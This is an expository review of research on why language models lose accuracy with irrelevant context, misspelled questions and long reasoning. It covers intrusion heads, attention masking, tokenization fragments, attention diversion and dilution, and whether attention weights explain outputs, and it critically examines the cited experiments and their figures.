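The output of such a head is a sum over positions, so it splits into a part from the prefix, $P_h$, and a part from everything else, $U_h$. The prefix part promoted the distracting words. It accounted for 94% of the increase in support for them in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 32% in Mistral-7B. But the prefix part, such as content about computers, had almost no direct effect on the right answer. Support for the right answer fell because $U_h$, the part from the question, contributed less. When the answer was "Berlin", for example, the heads added less of the content about Germany's capital that would have raised support for it.

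In Llama and Mistral, the prefix drew hardly any attention away from the question. It gained only about a tenth of these heads' attention, nearly all of it from the attention sink at the start of the text. The largest loss of support in these two models was in what the heads took from the last position itself, so the vector there had probably changed already. In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, the prefix gained about a quarter of the attention, and more than a third of this came from the words that express the relation, such as "capital". Attention drift, a shift of attention away from the question, could therefore explain more of the lost support in those two models.

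The paper's own results limit how much the intrusion heads can explain. In Llama, the right answer's logit fell by 1.45, but the selected heads' direct contribution to it fell by only 0.06. The heads can also act through later layers, and restoring the clean outputs of the twenty highest-scoring heads recovered 24% of the loss in Llama, 18% in Mistral and 93% in GPT-2 XL. Measured against neutral filler of the same length, the irrelevant text still promoted its own words, but most of the loss of support for the right answer disappeared. Much of the weakening may therefore come from having any text at all before the question.

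The network rescales the final vector before it computes the logits, so a large copied component could shrink everything else in the vector, including the support for "Berlin". The direct contributions also leave out this possible effect, because the measurements hold the rescaling fixed.

Intrusion heads appear to be different from entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. The two sets also share no heads, but this is weak evidence because two random sets of these sizes would share none about half the time.

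### Masking about ten heads

Deleting the intrusion heads would also remove the support they still give to the right answer. Instead, Kukreja and colleagues masked the attention from the last position to the prefix in these heads only. The softmax then shares out the blocked weight among the remaining positions. If the prefix had a share $a$ of the head's attention before, the output is no longer $P_h + U_h$ but

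$$o'_h = \frac{U_h}{1-a}$$

Masking the prefix removes its part of the head's output. The part from the question grows because the softmax divides every remaining weight by $1 - a$, where $a$ is the prefix's share of the attention. If the prefix had 20% of the attention, the question's part grows by 25%. The equation assumes that the head's inputs stay the same, which isn't exactly true when the mask applies in several layers.

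For the main test, the researchers picked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out any that are also important for retrieving useful context. They chose the heads once, using factual questions like the one about Germany, and kept the same heads for four other tasks. Two of these, GSM-DC and GSM-IC, are the arithmetic problems with distractors described earlier. The third, HotpotQA, has questions that require two Wikipedia passages, and the researchers added unrelated paragraphs to those passages. For the fourth, PubMedQA, they added irrelevant abstracts to the one that answers a biomedical question.

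They measured recovery as the share of the lost accuracy that came back,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{E - D}{C - D}$$

where $C$ is the accuracy without distractors, $D$ the accuracy with them and $E$ the accuracy with distractors and the intervention. On HotpotQA with eight added paragraphs, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and masking brought it back up to 47%. That is 29 of the 50 lost points, or 58%.

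| Task | Recovery with about ten heads masked (%) | Recovery with the oracle patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC | 58.5 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA | 63.3 | 99.3 |
| Average | 56.9 | 97.6 |

Average recovery dropped to 30.5% when the researchers instead masked the twenty highest-scoring heads, including those that also retrieve useful context. Choosing the right heads apparently matters more than masking many.

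The results behind the 57% average vary a lot. Masking did not help Llama on HotpotQA with four added paragraphs instead of eight. The GSM-IC figure comes from only two models. On PubMedQA, recovery was 45% rather than 63% when the researchers compared all the interventions under the same conditions. The averages also exclude cases in which the added text did no harm. In one, an irrelevant abstract had raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and masking lowered it to 57%.

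It's also unclear why masking helps so much on these tasks when it did so little on the simple factual questions. On those questions, masking twenty heads changed the probability of the right answer by only about 2% of its value in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and didn't always raise it. Perhaps the extra paragraphs in HotpotQA contain plausible wrong answers, so blocking access to them helps more than blocking access to a remark about computers.

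The oracle patch replaces the entire vector at the last position with the one from a run without the distractors, and repeats this for every token the model writes. In three of the four models, the researchers applied it at layer 30 of 32, where the network has nearly finished computing the next token, so the patch comes close to inserting the answer from the clean run. The 97.6% recovery therefore shows that little of the damage arises after that point, but not where it starts. The patch also requires running the model on the clean prompt, and anyone who can do that could use the answer from that run instead.

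Masking needs no clean run, but someone has to specify which positions in the prompt to mask. Masking did little harm when the prefix was purely helpful, lowering the log-probability of the right answer by at most 0.024. When a prompt contained both a helpful and an irrelevant sentence, masking all the context made the right answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. In a search product, the start and end of each retrieved passage are known, but not which passages are irrelevant, and masking can't identify them.

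*The Intrusion Pathway* is a recent preprint, and its main tests use base models of about 7 billion parameters, which have had no training as chat assistants. The researchers tried the oracle patch, but not the mask, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, masking ten heads changed the right answer's logit on factual questions by less than 0.02.

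## How misspelled words disturb attention and reasoning

A typing error changes the tokens of the question itself, whereas putting "Computers are useful." before the question about Germany leaves them unchanged. The model therefore has to recover the intended word before it can use it. Some attention weight also moves to the unusual pieces of the misspelled word, an effect called attention diversion. The most detailed evidence on this effect comes from a 2026 study that compared typing errors with harmless filler words.

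### From one wrong letter to several tokens

Most language models split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. To build the list of tokens, a program starts with single bytes (each English letter is one byte). It finds the pair of tokens that most often occur side by side in a large collection of text, adds the merged pair to the list as a new token, and repeats this many times. To split a new text, it applies the same merges in the same order.

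For a common word, the tokenizer usually keeps merging pieces until only one token is left. A wrong letter stops the merging early. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which is related to age.

Tokens don't cross the spaces between words, so inserting "um" adds a token or two without changing the tokens of any other word. Fillers and typing errors can both lengthen a prompt, but only typing errors change the tokens of words that were already there.

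### Typing errors and fillers compared

The diversion study altered a fixed share of the words in each prompt. Keyboard errors replace a letter with one from a nearby key, swaps switch two neighboring characters, and fillers are words such as "um". The main models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Besides GSM8K, the study used BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (a choice between two ways to do something practical) and HellaSwag (a choice between four endings to a description).

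Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of the unaltered GSM8K problems. Its accuracy on the altered ones was as follows:

| Words altered | Keyboard errors (%) | Swapped letters (%) | Fillers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.0 | 69.2 | 83.6 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |
| 20% | 46.1 | 33.8 | 84.2 |
| 30% | 19.1 | 16.3 | 84.0 |

The other three models showed the same pattern. With 30% of the words misspelled, all four models scored close to chance on PIQA. Fillers never lowered any model's score by 5 points or more on any benchmark.

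The researchers picked the words at random, so these figures estimate the average harm from very careless typing, with one word in three misspelled. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) had examined deliberately harmful errors, such as "beec" for "beef" in a problem about beef jerky.

Larger models are somewhat less affected by misspellings. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name the word that fits a definition, using only definitions each model had previously answered correctly. Adding one letter to the most important word in the definition lowered accuracy to 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. In the diversion study, keyboard errors lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on GSM8K by only 1 point, but swaps lowered it by 13.

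A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how well it handles typing errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognizing what a user wants from a short request. The model with the highest accuracy on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typing errors as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Putting all the text in lower case did no measurable harm.

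The effect of typing errors also depends on the benchmark. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typing errors increased, but there was no clear trend on the much harder GPQA. Some of the models were small, with as few as 1 billion parameters, and may already have scored too low on GPQA for typing errors to reduce their accuracy much.

### The diversion ratio

The diversion ratio is the share of attention weight that goes to the tokens of the altered words, averaged over all attention layers. With swapped letters in 10% of the words, the ratio was 0.10 in Llama, 0.12 in Mistral, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.31 in Qwen. With fillers, it stayed below 0.025. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the ratio peaked in layers 11 to 15 and again in layers 30 to 32.

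Correctly spelled words also receive some attention, so these numbers need a baseline. In a check on one of the later experiments, the misspelled words received 12.1% of the attention, compared with 7.9% when the same words were spelled correctly. The misspellings therefore accounted for only about 4 of the 12 percentage points.

In the study's own example, keyboard errors lengthened a GSM8K problem from 48 tokens to 63, and 67% of Llama's attention in layers 12 to 15 went to the fragments. The model then answered 4, a number copied from the problem, instead of 14. This example is extreme, since Llama's average ratio for this kind of error was 0.08.

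More diversion doesn't mean a greater loss of accuracy, either. With 20% of the words swapped, Llama had a ratio of 0.15 and lost 53 points on GSM8K, while Qwen had a ratio of 0.45 and lost 51. This comparison is loose because Qwen uses standard attention in only some of its layers. But Llama's ratio was also lower on GSM8K than on BoolQ, even though it lost much more accuracy on GSM8K.

Tsuji and colleagues also compared attention to misspelled words with attention to correctly spelled words cut into the same number of tokens. The heads that reacted most to the misspelling spread their attention more widely instead of concentrating it on particular tokens. A head can spread its attention over more tokens and still give the fragments a larger total, so this finding is consistent with the diversion ratio. It also suggests that some of the change comes from the model using the wider context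 to work out the word.

### Restoring the attention, the content or both

A misspelling changes both the starting vectors that enter the network and the attention scores. To separate these effects, the researchers ran each model on a misspelled prompt and replaced the starting vectors, the attention scores, or both with those from the correctly spelled prompt.

The two prompts have different numbers of tokens, so a program first matched each position in one to a position in the other. If a word's single token corresponds to $K$ fragments, copying its score $s$ to each of them would count it $K$ times in the softmax. The researchers therefore subtracted $\ln K$ from each copy, which keeps the total the same:

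$$K \cdot e^{s - \ln K} = e^s$$

They used swapped letters in 10% of the words, with 100 GSM8K problems for each of the four models:

| | Misspelled content | Correct content |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the misspelled prompt | Starting point | Significant gain in one model |
| Attention from the correct prompt | Significant loss in three models | 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy recovered in three models |

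The researchers concluded that the two kinds of damage are linked. Directing the model's attention to the right place doesn't help if the content there is wrong, and may be worse than leaving the attention unchanged.

The first part of that seems right, but the experiment may exaggerate the coupling between content and attention. A head computes its attention scores from the vectors in the stream, so restoring the content perfectly would also have restored the attention. The actual restoration was only approximate. Where a misspelled "young" had been split into two fragments, the researchers wrote the vector for "young" into both positions, so the model received something like "a young young swan". The restored attention corrected for such copies, unlike the attention the model computed itself. Restoring both content and attention may therefore have worked better partly because it compensated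 for the duplication that restoring the content had introduced.

The range of 45% to 71% is also imprecise, because it comes from 100 problems per model. The researchers ran the same test on BoolQ but didn't calculate recovery there, because the misspellings had lowered scores by only 4 to 10 points. The evidence for coupling therefore comes from one benchmark and one kind of error.

In a simpler test with keyboard errors, researchers replaced about three starting vectors per problem with correct ones and did not change the attention. Llama's accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on the clean problems. This test also used only 100 problems, but it shows that correcting the content alone can help.

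When the researchers scaled down the attention to unusual tokens, those whose vectors were far from the average, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. One reason may be that the model needs this attention to put the word back together. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models correctly spelled text cut into single characters. Inside the network, the vectors came to resemble those of the whole words. When the team blocked attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers, the models recovered fewer words and their accuracy fell.

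But the tokens with the most unusual vectors probably also include the attention sink at the start of the prompt. Suppressing the sink could lower accuracy even if every word were spelled correctly, so the 31 points may be weak evidence about misspellings.

### Which words are damaged

The amount of attention that misspelled words divert doesn't determine how much they reduce accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems that each contain one irrelevant sentence. The researchers swapped letters either in the part of the problem needed for the answer or in an equally long irrelevant part. Attention moved to the fragments of the misspelled words in both cases. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the swaps were in the needed part and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant part, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. These figures combine 400 examples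 from the four models.

Among 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean GSM8K problem, swaps made the answer wrong 77% of the time if they altered a number and 33% if they didn't. Neither the share of altered words nor the diversion ratio helped predict which answers would change once the analysis accounted for whether a number was altered.

However, some of the loss on GSM8K comes from changing the problem rather than from failures of the model. In the beef jerky problem, a bag of 30 sticks costs $18 and Archie gets $3 off, so each stick costs 50 cents. If a swap turns $18 into $81, the right answer becomes 260 cents. The benchmark marks that answer wrong, even though no reader could have recovered the original number.

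A number like this is also usually too short to split into fragments, according to the study. Damage to a number, the best predictor of a wrong answer, can therefore cause errors without fragmentation or diverted attention. Ordinary misspellings still do harm, since a third of the correct answers changed without any damage to a number, and scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks also fell.

### How much harm comes from splitting

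The researchers attribute the damage to words being split into fragments, not to the extra length. The fillers support this, because they lengthen the prompt but have almost no effect. The researchers also ran a control with prompts of matched length, but its result for swapped letters doesn't fit their explanation.

A further analysis covered 4,160 cases in which the model had answered the clean prompt correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer, and almost tripled them when the analysis also included the number of added tokens. According to the study's text, added tokens then had no effect of their own, but its table shows a strong association between more added tokens and fewer errors. BoolQ may be responsible, since its long passages gain many tokens and its questions are fairly robust to misspelling.

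Fragmentation also rises with the share of altered words, which ranged from 5% to 30% in this analysis. Because fragmentation partly measures how much of the spelling is lost, it can't show that splitting words causes the damage.

Other kinds of error break the link between splitting and harm. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 GSM8K problems with words misheard by speech recognition (replaced by words that sound the same) or with characters misread by a scanner:

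| Alteration | Words altered | New tokens, relative to the clean prompt (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 95 |
| Misheard words | 10% | 0 | 93 |
| Keyboard errors | 10% | 3.5 | 90 |
| Swapped letters | 10% | 4.8 | 79 |
| Scanning errors | 10% | 6.1 | 91 |
| Scanning errors | 20% | 15.4 | 93 |

Scanning errors produced the most new tokens but did little harm, while swaps led to a low score. The researchers attribute this to scanning errors leaving familiar fragments and swaps leaving rare ones. Swapped digits might explain the low score equally well.

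Splitting can be tested without any misspelling, because the same word can usually be written with several combinations of tokens. When Zheng and colleagues split correctly spelled GSM8K problems at random, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 11.7 points and Qwen-2.5-7B's by 6.1. Splitting the problems into single characters lowered the scores by 16.0 and 8.5 points, respectively. In the diversion study, swaps in only 5% of the words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 15.6 points, about as much as splitting the entire prompt into characters. The two experiments used different prompts, but wrong letters seem to do far more damage than splitting alone.

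Jain, Day and Can (2026) got the opposite result in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. On the programming tasks of HumanEval, splitting correct text into unusual tokens harmed OLMo-2 7B more than typing errors did. OLMo-2 was also the least robust of the three models that Zheng and colleagues tested, losing 35.8 points on GSM8K when they split the text into characters. The effect of unusual splits evidently depends a lot on the model.

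### Repairing the text

If misspelled words cause the trouble, correcting them first seems the obvious remedy. The researchers tried this with 100 BoolQ questions and 100 GSM8K problems, again with 10% of the words altered. They used a spell-checker, a prompt that took the errors into account, and self-repair, in which Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the text before answering. They also had the larger Llama-3.3-70B do the rewriting. The table converts their results into the change in the number of correct answers out of 100:

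| Method | BoolQ, keyboard errors | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard errors | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Prompt about errors | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Rewriting by the 70B model | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The misspellings had reduced Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers by 10 to 16 in each column, so the spell-checker's effects are too small to distinguish from chance. The spell-checker also sometimes chose the wrong dictionary word, which is harder for the model to detect than a misspelling.

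Self-repair lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%. The researchers attributed this to changes in the passage that the question depended on. But guessing would get about half of BoolQ's yes/no questions right, so something else probably went wrong too, perhaps with the format of the answers.

The researchers also built a program that looks for words that are rare, unexpected or split into many pieces, and replaces them with similar dictionary words. It was fairly good at finding misspellings and restored the original word about two thirds of the time, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of four models on either benchmark. It can't detect a changed number, such as $18 becoming $81, because both look normal.

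Putting the original tokens back was certain to restore accuracy completely, and it did, because this recreates the clean prompt. The result confirms that the misspellings cause the loss, but the method can't fix a prompt when nobody has the correct text.

### GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning

Reasoning made gpt-5.4 more stable when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put made-up words before the question. The diversion study found no such benefit with misspelled questions. It tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with high reasoning effort, using 100 questions from each benchmark and errors in 10% of the words. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

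| Benchmark | Keyboard errors, reasoning off | Keyboard errors, high effort | Swaps, reasoning off | Swaps, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
| PIQA | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| HellaSwag | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| GSM8K | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |
| Average | −9.3 | −14.7 | −5.0 | −8.7 |

The results are better evidence that reasoning failed to help than that it did harm. The researchers concluded that reasoning increases the damage from misspellings, perhaps by carrying an early misreading through more steps, but most of the difference comes from HellaSwag. Without it, the average loss from keyboard errors is 10.3 points with reasoning off and 12.0 with high effort, and on PIQA the model did better with reasoning.

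GPT-4o's results give an idea of how noisy such small samples are. When it answered GSM8K problems directly, its accuracy was 42% on clean text and 50% on text with keyboard errors, even though the errors surely didn't make the problems easier. Using a chain of thought raised its accuracy on clean text to 90%, but its accuracy on text with swapped letters was only 70%.

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use tools, also found reasoning models less robust than other models in most of its scenarios. The reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise and made up information to explain it. The benchmark covers other kinds of noise, such as faulty tool output, so it doesn't show what causes the losses on misspelled questions. The cause is clear when a number has been changed, because reasoning can't recover a price of $18 from a prompt that gives it as $81.

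## Whether attention leaves the question during long reasoning

High reasoning effort did not protect GPT-5.4 against misspelled questions. One popular explanation for such failures is attention drift, in which a model gives less attention to the question the longer it reasons. The question's share of attention does tend to fall, but it is much harder to show that this causes wrong answers.

### A fixed question in a growing text

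A model's own reasoning competes with the question for attention. If a head attends equally to all tokens, a prompt of $P$ tokens has this share of its attention after $t$ generated tokens:

$$\frac{P}{P + t}$$

Once the reasoning is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's share of attention is close to $P/t$, so doubling the reasoning halves it. In *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (Lei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote about 16,700 tokens of reasoning per problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The problems were about 140 tokens long, so a head that attended equally to every token would give them 0.8% of its attention by the end.

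Trained heads don't spread attention uniformly, so the question's real share can be much larger than uniform attention would give it. The reasoning can also come to contain the information the model needs from the question. In the beef jerky problem, once the model has written that Archie pays $15 for 30 sticks, it no longer needs the original price or the discount. A head that then attends to this line instead of the question is attending to what the next step depends on, so the shift isn't harmful.

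### The no-hair result

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) asked how much of a prompt remains in a model's vectors as more text follows it. The term "no-hair" comes from physics, where a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same passage. Any difference between the two runs within the passage must then come from the prompts. If $h_l(t)$ and $h'_l(t)$ are the residual streams after layer $l$ at the passage's $t$-th token, the size of the difference is

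$$\delta_l(t) = \lVert h'_l(t) - h_l(t) \rVert$$

The prompt can reach a later token by two routes. A head can read it directly, with a share of attention that shrinks as the passage grows. A head can also read an earlier token of the passage that has already absorbed something from the prompt, which Xiang calls relay. The first layer has no relay, because the passage's vectors are still identical in both runs when that layer reads them. Each further layer allows one more round. For a model with $L$ layers, Xiang proves that

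$$\delta_L(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the model's weights but not on $t$. Relay adds only powers of a logarithm, which grow more slowly than $t$, so the difference eventually shrinks towards zero at a rate close to $1/t$.

Like the dispersion lemma, the proof requires attention scores to stay within fixed limits. It also requires the vectors to stay away from zero where the network rescales them, which Xiang checked on sample texts but did not prove in general. The theorem doesn't cover layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, or methods such as Scalable-Softmax that raise the scores as the text gets longer.

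The theorem does not help predict what happens in a real reasoning trace. Xiang points out that the bound becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $Pe^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the first layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, the median gap was 17 to 18. With a gap that large, even a 25-token prompt would have to be followed by well over 600 million tokens before the bound became informative.

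### How fast the trace fades in practice

Xiang therefore also measured the fading, using 400 pairs of prompts and passages from Wikipedia. The part of the difference that was common to all passages shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means faster fading. The values for each model's last layer were:

| Model | $\alpha$ before training | $\alpha$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.36 | 0.66 |
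| Pythia-1b | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.55 |

With an exponent of 0.6, the trace of a change to the prompt falls to about a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long. Training made the trace fade faster, apparently because untrained networks relay prompt information with hardly any loss, while trained ones do not. The size of the change barely affected the rate. In Pythia-160m, the trace of a single swapped word faded about as fast as that of a completely different sentence (exponents of 0.69 and 0.70).

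Part of the measured fading comes from a change in the direction of the difference between the two runs. In the trained models, that direction came to depend more on the passage, so the differences partly cancelled when Xiang averaged them over passages. Their size shrank more slowly than the average did. The measurements also stop at about 2,000 tokens, and in the Qwen models the fading had slowed in most layers by then, so extending these exponents to 16,000 tokens of reasoning is uncertain.

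This fading also may not be a fault. The passages were unrelated to the prompts, so a model that is good at predicting Wikipedia should stop using the prompt. Reasoning text is about the question, which might make the prompt's influence last longer. A preliminary run counts against this, since text that the model had generated from the prompt gave exponents within 0.1 of those for human-written text. However, none of the models measured had been trained in reasoning or conversation.

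When a model writes its own continuation, two prompts normally lead to different texts, and each prompt can keep affecting the output through the text already generated. Xiang tested this by training a simple classifier to identify which of two prompts had produced a short stretch of generated text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase, but it still identified the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, where guessing gives 50%. A text that starts in French mostly continues in French, even though the trace of the French prompt in the vectors fades about as fast as any other.

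The same probably holds for reasoning. When Liao and colleagues altered only the number in a model's first reasoning step, final accuracy fell by tens of points, so early text can still decide the answer much later. A model that copies a number from the question correctly can then stop attending to the question without harm, but it would have to attend to the question again to detect a copying error.

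### Forcing attention back to the prompt

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens:

$$s \cdot \ln\frac{q+1}{P}$$

Here $q$ is the position of the token that is attending, and $s$ sets the strength. At $s = 1$, the bonus grows just fast enough to cancel the $1/t$ decline under uniform attention. As a placebo, Xiang gave an equally strong bonus to a stretch of the same length at the start of the passage. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so an increase is a cost. The results for the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m were:

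| Strength | $\alpha$, bonus on the prompt | Rise in perplexity (%) | $\alpha$, placebo | Rise in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1 | 0.53 | 10.3 |

The bonus on the prompt slowed the fading much more than the placebo did. The placebo had some effect because the first tokens of the passage carry traces of the prompt. When Xiang fitted a separate bonus for each head, the fading in the last layer stopped, but perplexity rose by at least 140%.

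Xiang concludes that the fading requires dilution. The experiment shows something slightly weaker, that attention to the prompt controls how much of the prompt remains in the vectors. A bonus raises attention to the prompt regardless of why it was low, so it would also work if the model had learned to prefer recent text. The experiment also measures a trace in the vectors, not whether the model answers correctly.

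A second experiment did measure behavior. Xiang told two small chat models to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens. An attention bonus of strength 0.5 on the instruction raised the share of texts entirely in French from 31% to 94% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the bonus. A constant bonus worked as well as one that grew with length, so the improvement came from more attention to the instruction rather than from correcting for dilution specifically. The bonus also raised the share of the larger model's texts that drifted into talking about the instruction itself, from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

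An instruction to write in French is an unusually favorable case for a permanent attention bonus, because the instruction applies equally to every token. Solving a problem draws on different parts of the question at different times, so applying that bonus to the whole question could easily interfere.

### Attention to earlier conclusions

Lei and colleagues studied attention to "critical insights", the few intermediate conclusions that an answer depends on. They had Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B reason about 60 AIME problems and used a much larger model to mark five to seven insights in each trace. Then they inserted line breaks and spaces between each insight and the answer, which increased the distance by up to 40%. The insight and everything before it stayed the same.

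At the largest distance, the raw attention score from the answer to the insight had fallen by 19.2% in Qwen and 3.3% in Gemma. Both declines were statistically significant. The score is the value before the softmax, averaged over all heads in the last layer (for Gemma, the last layer that attends to the whole text).

These percentages measure changes in raw scores, not lost attention. Lei and colleagues used raw scores because attention weights fall mechanically as a text gets longer, and raw scores leave out that dilution and capture only the effect of distance. But a percentage change in a raw score has no fixed meaning. Suppose the insight's score falls from 10 to 8. If the competing tokens' scores fall from 5 to 3, every attention weight stays the same. If they stay at 5, the insight's weight relative to each of them shrinks by a factor of about 7. The insight's score falls by 20% in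 both cases, so the reported percentages can't be used to distinguish them. Nor can the percentages be compared between the two models.

The experiment also didn't test whether the added distance made the answers worse. Blank filler may not behave like reasoning text, since Liu found that whitespace lowered accuracy much more than neutral sentences did.

Another test from the same paper is more informative. Lei and colleagues changed what stood in Qwen3-8B's reasoning block and measured the probability of the right answer directly afterwards:

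| Content of the reasoning block | Tokens | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 16,731 | 0.512 |
| Full reasoning, then insights | 16,967 | 0.545 |
| Full reasoning, then question and insights | 17,109 | 0.557 |
| Insights only | 236 | 0.387 |
| Question and insights | 378 | 0.273 |
| Random strings, then insights | 16,967 | 0.127 |

In every row that includes the insights, they come right before the answer. Yet putting 16,700 tokens of random strings before them cut the probability from 0.387 to 0.127. So being close to the answer doesn't protect a conclusion when there is enough clutter elsewhere. That fits dilution, though in the experiments by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, made-up strings also changed answers at lengths where dilution can hardly matter.

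Repeating the question after the full reasoning added only 0.012 to the probability. The gain would probably have been larger if the main problem were that the model had lost track of the question by then. However, the model might have lost track earlier and already written down a wrong result, which a late reminder wouldn't fix. The insights themselves added 0.033, but some of that may come from the answer appearing in the list, because the instructions for this test didn't exclude it.

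### Several problems in one prompt

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made models reason at length about other problems before reaching the one that was graded. Each prompt contained several unrelated AIME problems to solve in order, and only the last counted. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had solved others before it. The proprietary models were less affected.

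For some of the smaller open models, the researchers also recorded where attention went while the model worked on the fourth of four problems. They added up the attention weights on each of three regions and averaged over heads and tokens:

- The system prompt and general instructions got up to 32.9% in the deeper layers.
- The three earlier problems and their solutions got between 10% and 16.5% in the middle and late layers.
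- The current problem and its solution got the rest.

Golikov and colleagues interpret the 10% to 16.5% as attention leaking to irrelevant text, but it looks small compared with uniform attention. If the four solutions are equally long, a head that weighted all tokens equally would give the earlier problems about 86% of its attention, on average, during the fourth.

The measurement can't show whether attention left the question, because it treats the current problem and the reasoning about it as one region. The researchers also didn't change the attention to see whether accuracy recovered. The decline in accuracy could have other causes. For example, the models may rarely have seen several hard problems in one prompt during training, and runs that hit the token limit counted as failures.

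### Attention sinks and other false signs of drift

The 32.9% on the system prompt is probably not a distraction, because that region includes the attention sink at the start of the text. The usual explanation for sinks is that attention weights have to add up to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere. A sink token typically adds little to the head's output, so moving weight from the question to the sink lowers the question's share without bringing in irrelevant content.

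Sinks also don't seem to start the fading that Xiang measured. In Pythia-160m, the fading sped up between training steps 128 and 512. At step 1,000, the first token still had at most 0.3% of the attention in every layer Xiang checked. Its share reached 5% to 10% in the deeper layers only later.

Relevant text changes a model's internal state too. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) added up to 15 snippets of context to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One series of snippets was relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors, and the other was irrelevant. The paper describes the irrelevant snippets inconsistently, as misleading in one place and as unrelated facts in another. According to the paper, the six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, absorbed the relevant snippets more deeply, while the irrelevant ones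 redirected their attention. A large internal change is therefore a poor sign of distraction, since useful information should also change the model's state.

Wei and colleagues also report that one measure of change in attention levelled off at about 0.69. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the highest value the measure can take, and it means that the attention patterns before and after the additions had almost no positions in common. The researchers interpret it as a threshold where the model's attention locks onto the wrong content. But they compared prompts of different lengths by filling the missing positions in the shorter one with values close to zero. With this method, lengthening a prompt can push the measure towards its maximum even if the model still attends to the same words at their new positions.

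### What attention weights can prove

Researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's output before large language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers with a single attention layer. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered. For many inputs, they also found a very different set of weights that led to almost the same prediction. They argued that if two incompatible attention patterns give the same output, neither can be the explanation for it.

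Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this standard is too strict. An output may have several adequate explanations, and weights found by searching after training, one input at a time, are not weights the model would have produced. Training whole models to make the same predictions with different attention was harder than searching for weights this way. On some of the datasets, a model with fixed, uniform weights did about as well as one with learned attention, so attention could not have explained much there.

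The problem is worse in large language models because they have many layers. By the time a late layer attends to a word of the reasoning, that word's vector may already hold information from the question. The layer then attends to the question indirectly, which the attention weights alone don't show.

Xiang's results suggest that attention weights are unreliable even for prediction. The amount of attention on the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's trace faded only between about training steps 512 and 1,000. Before that, it did not capture the information carried by relay. Afterwards, attention sinks dominated the weights but held nothing specific to the prompt. In Liu's trials with secret codes, the weights predicted well, but mostly in prompts with two conflicting codes.

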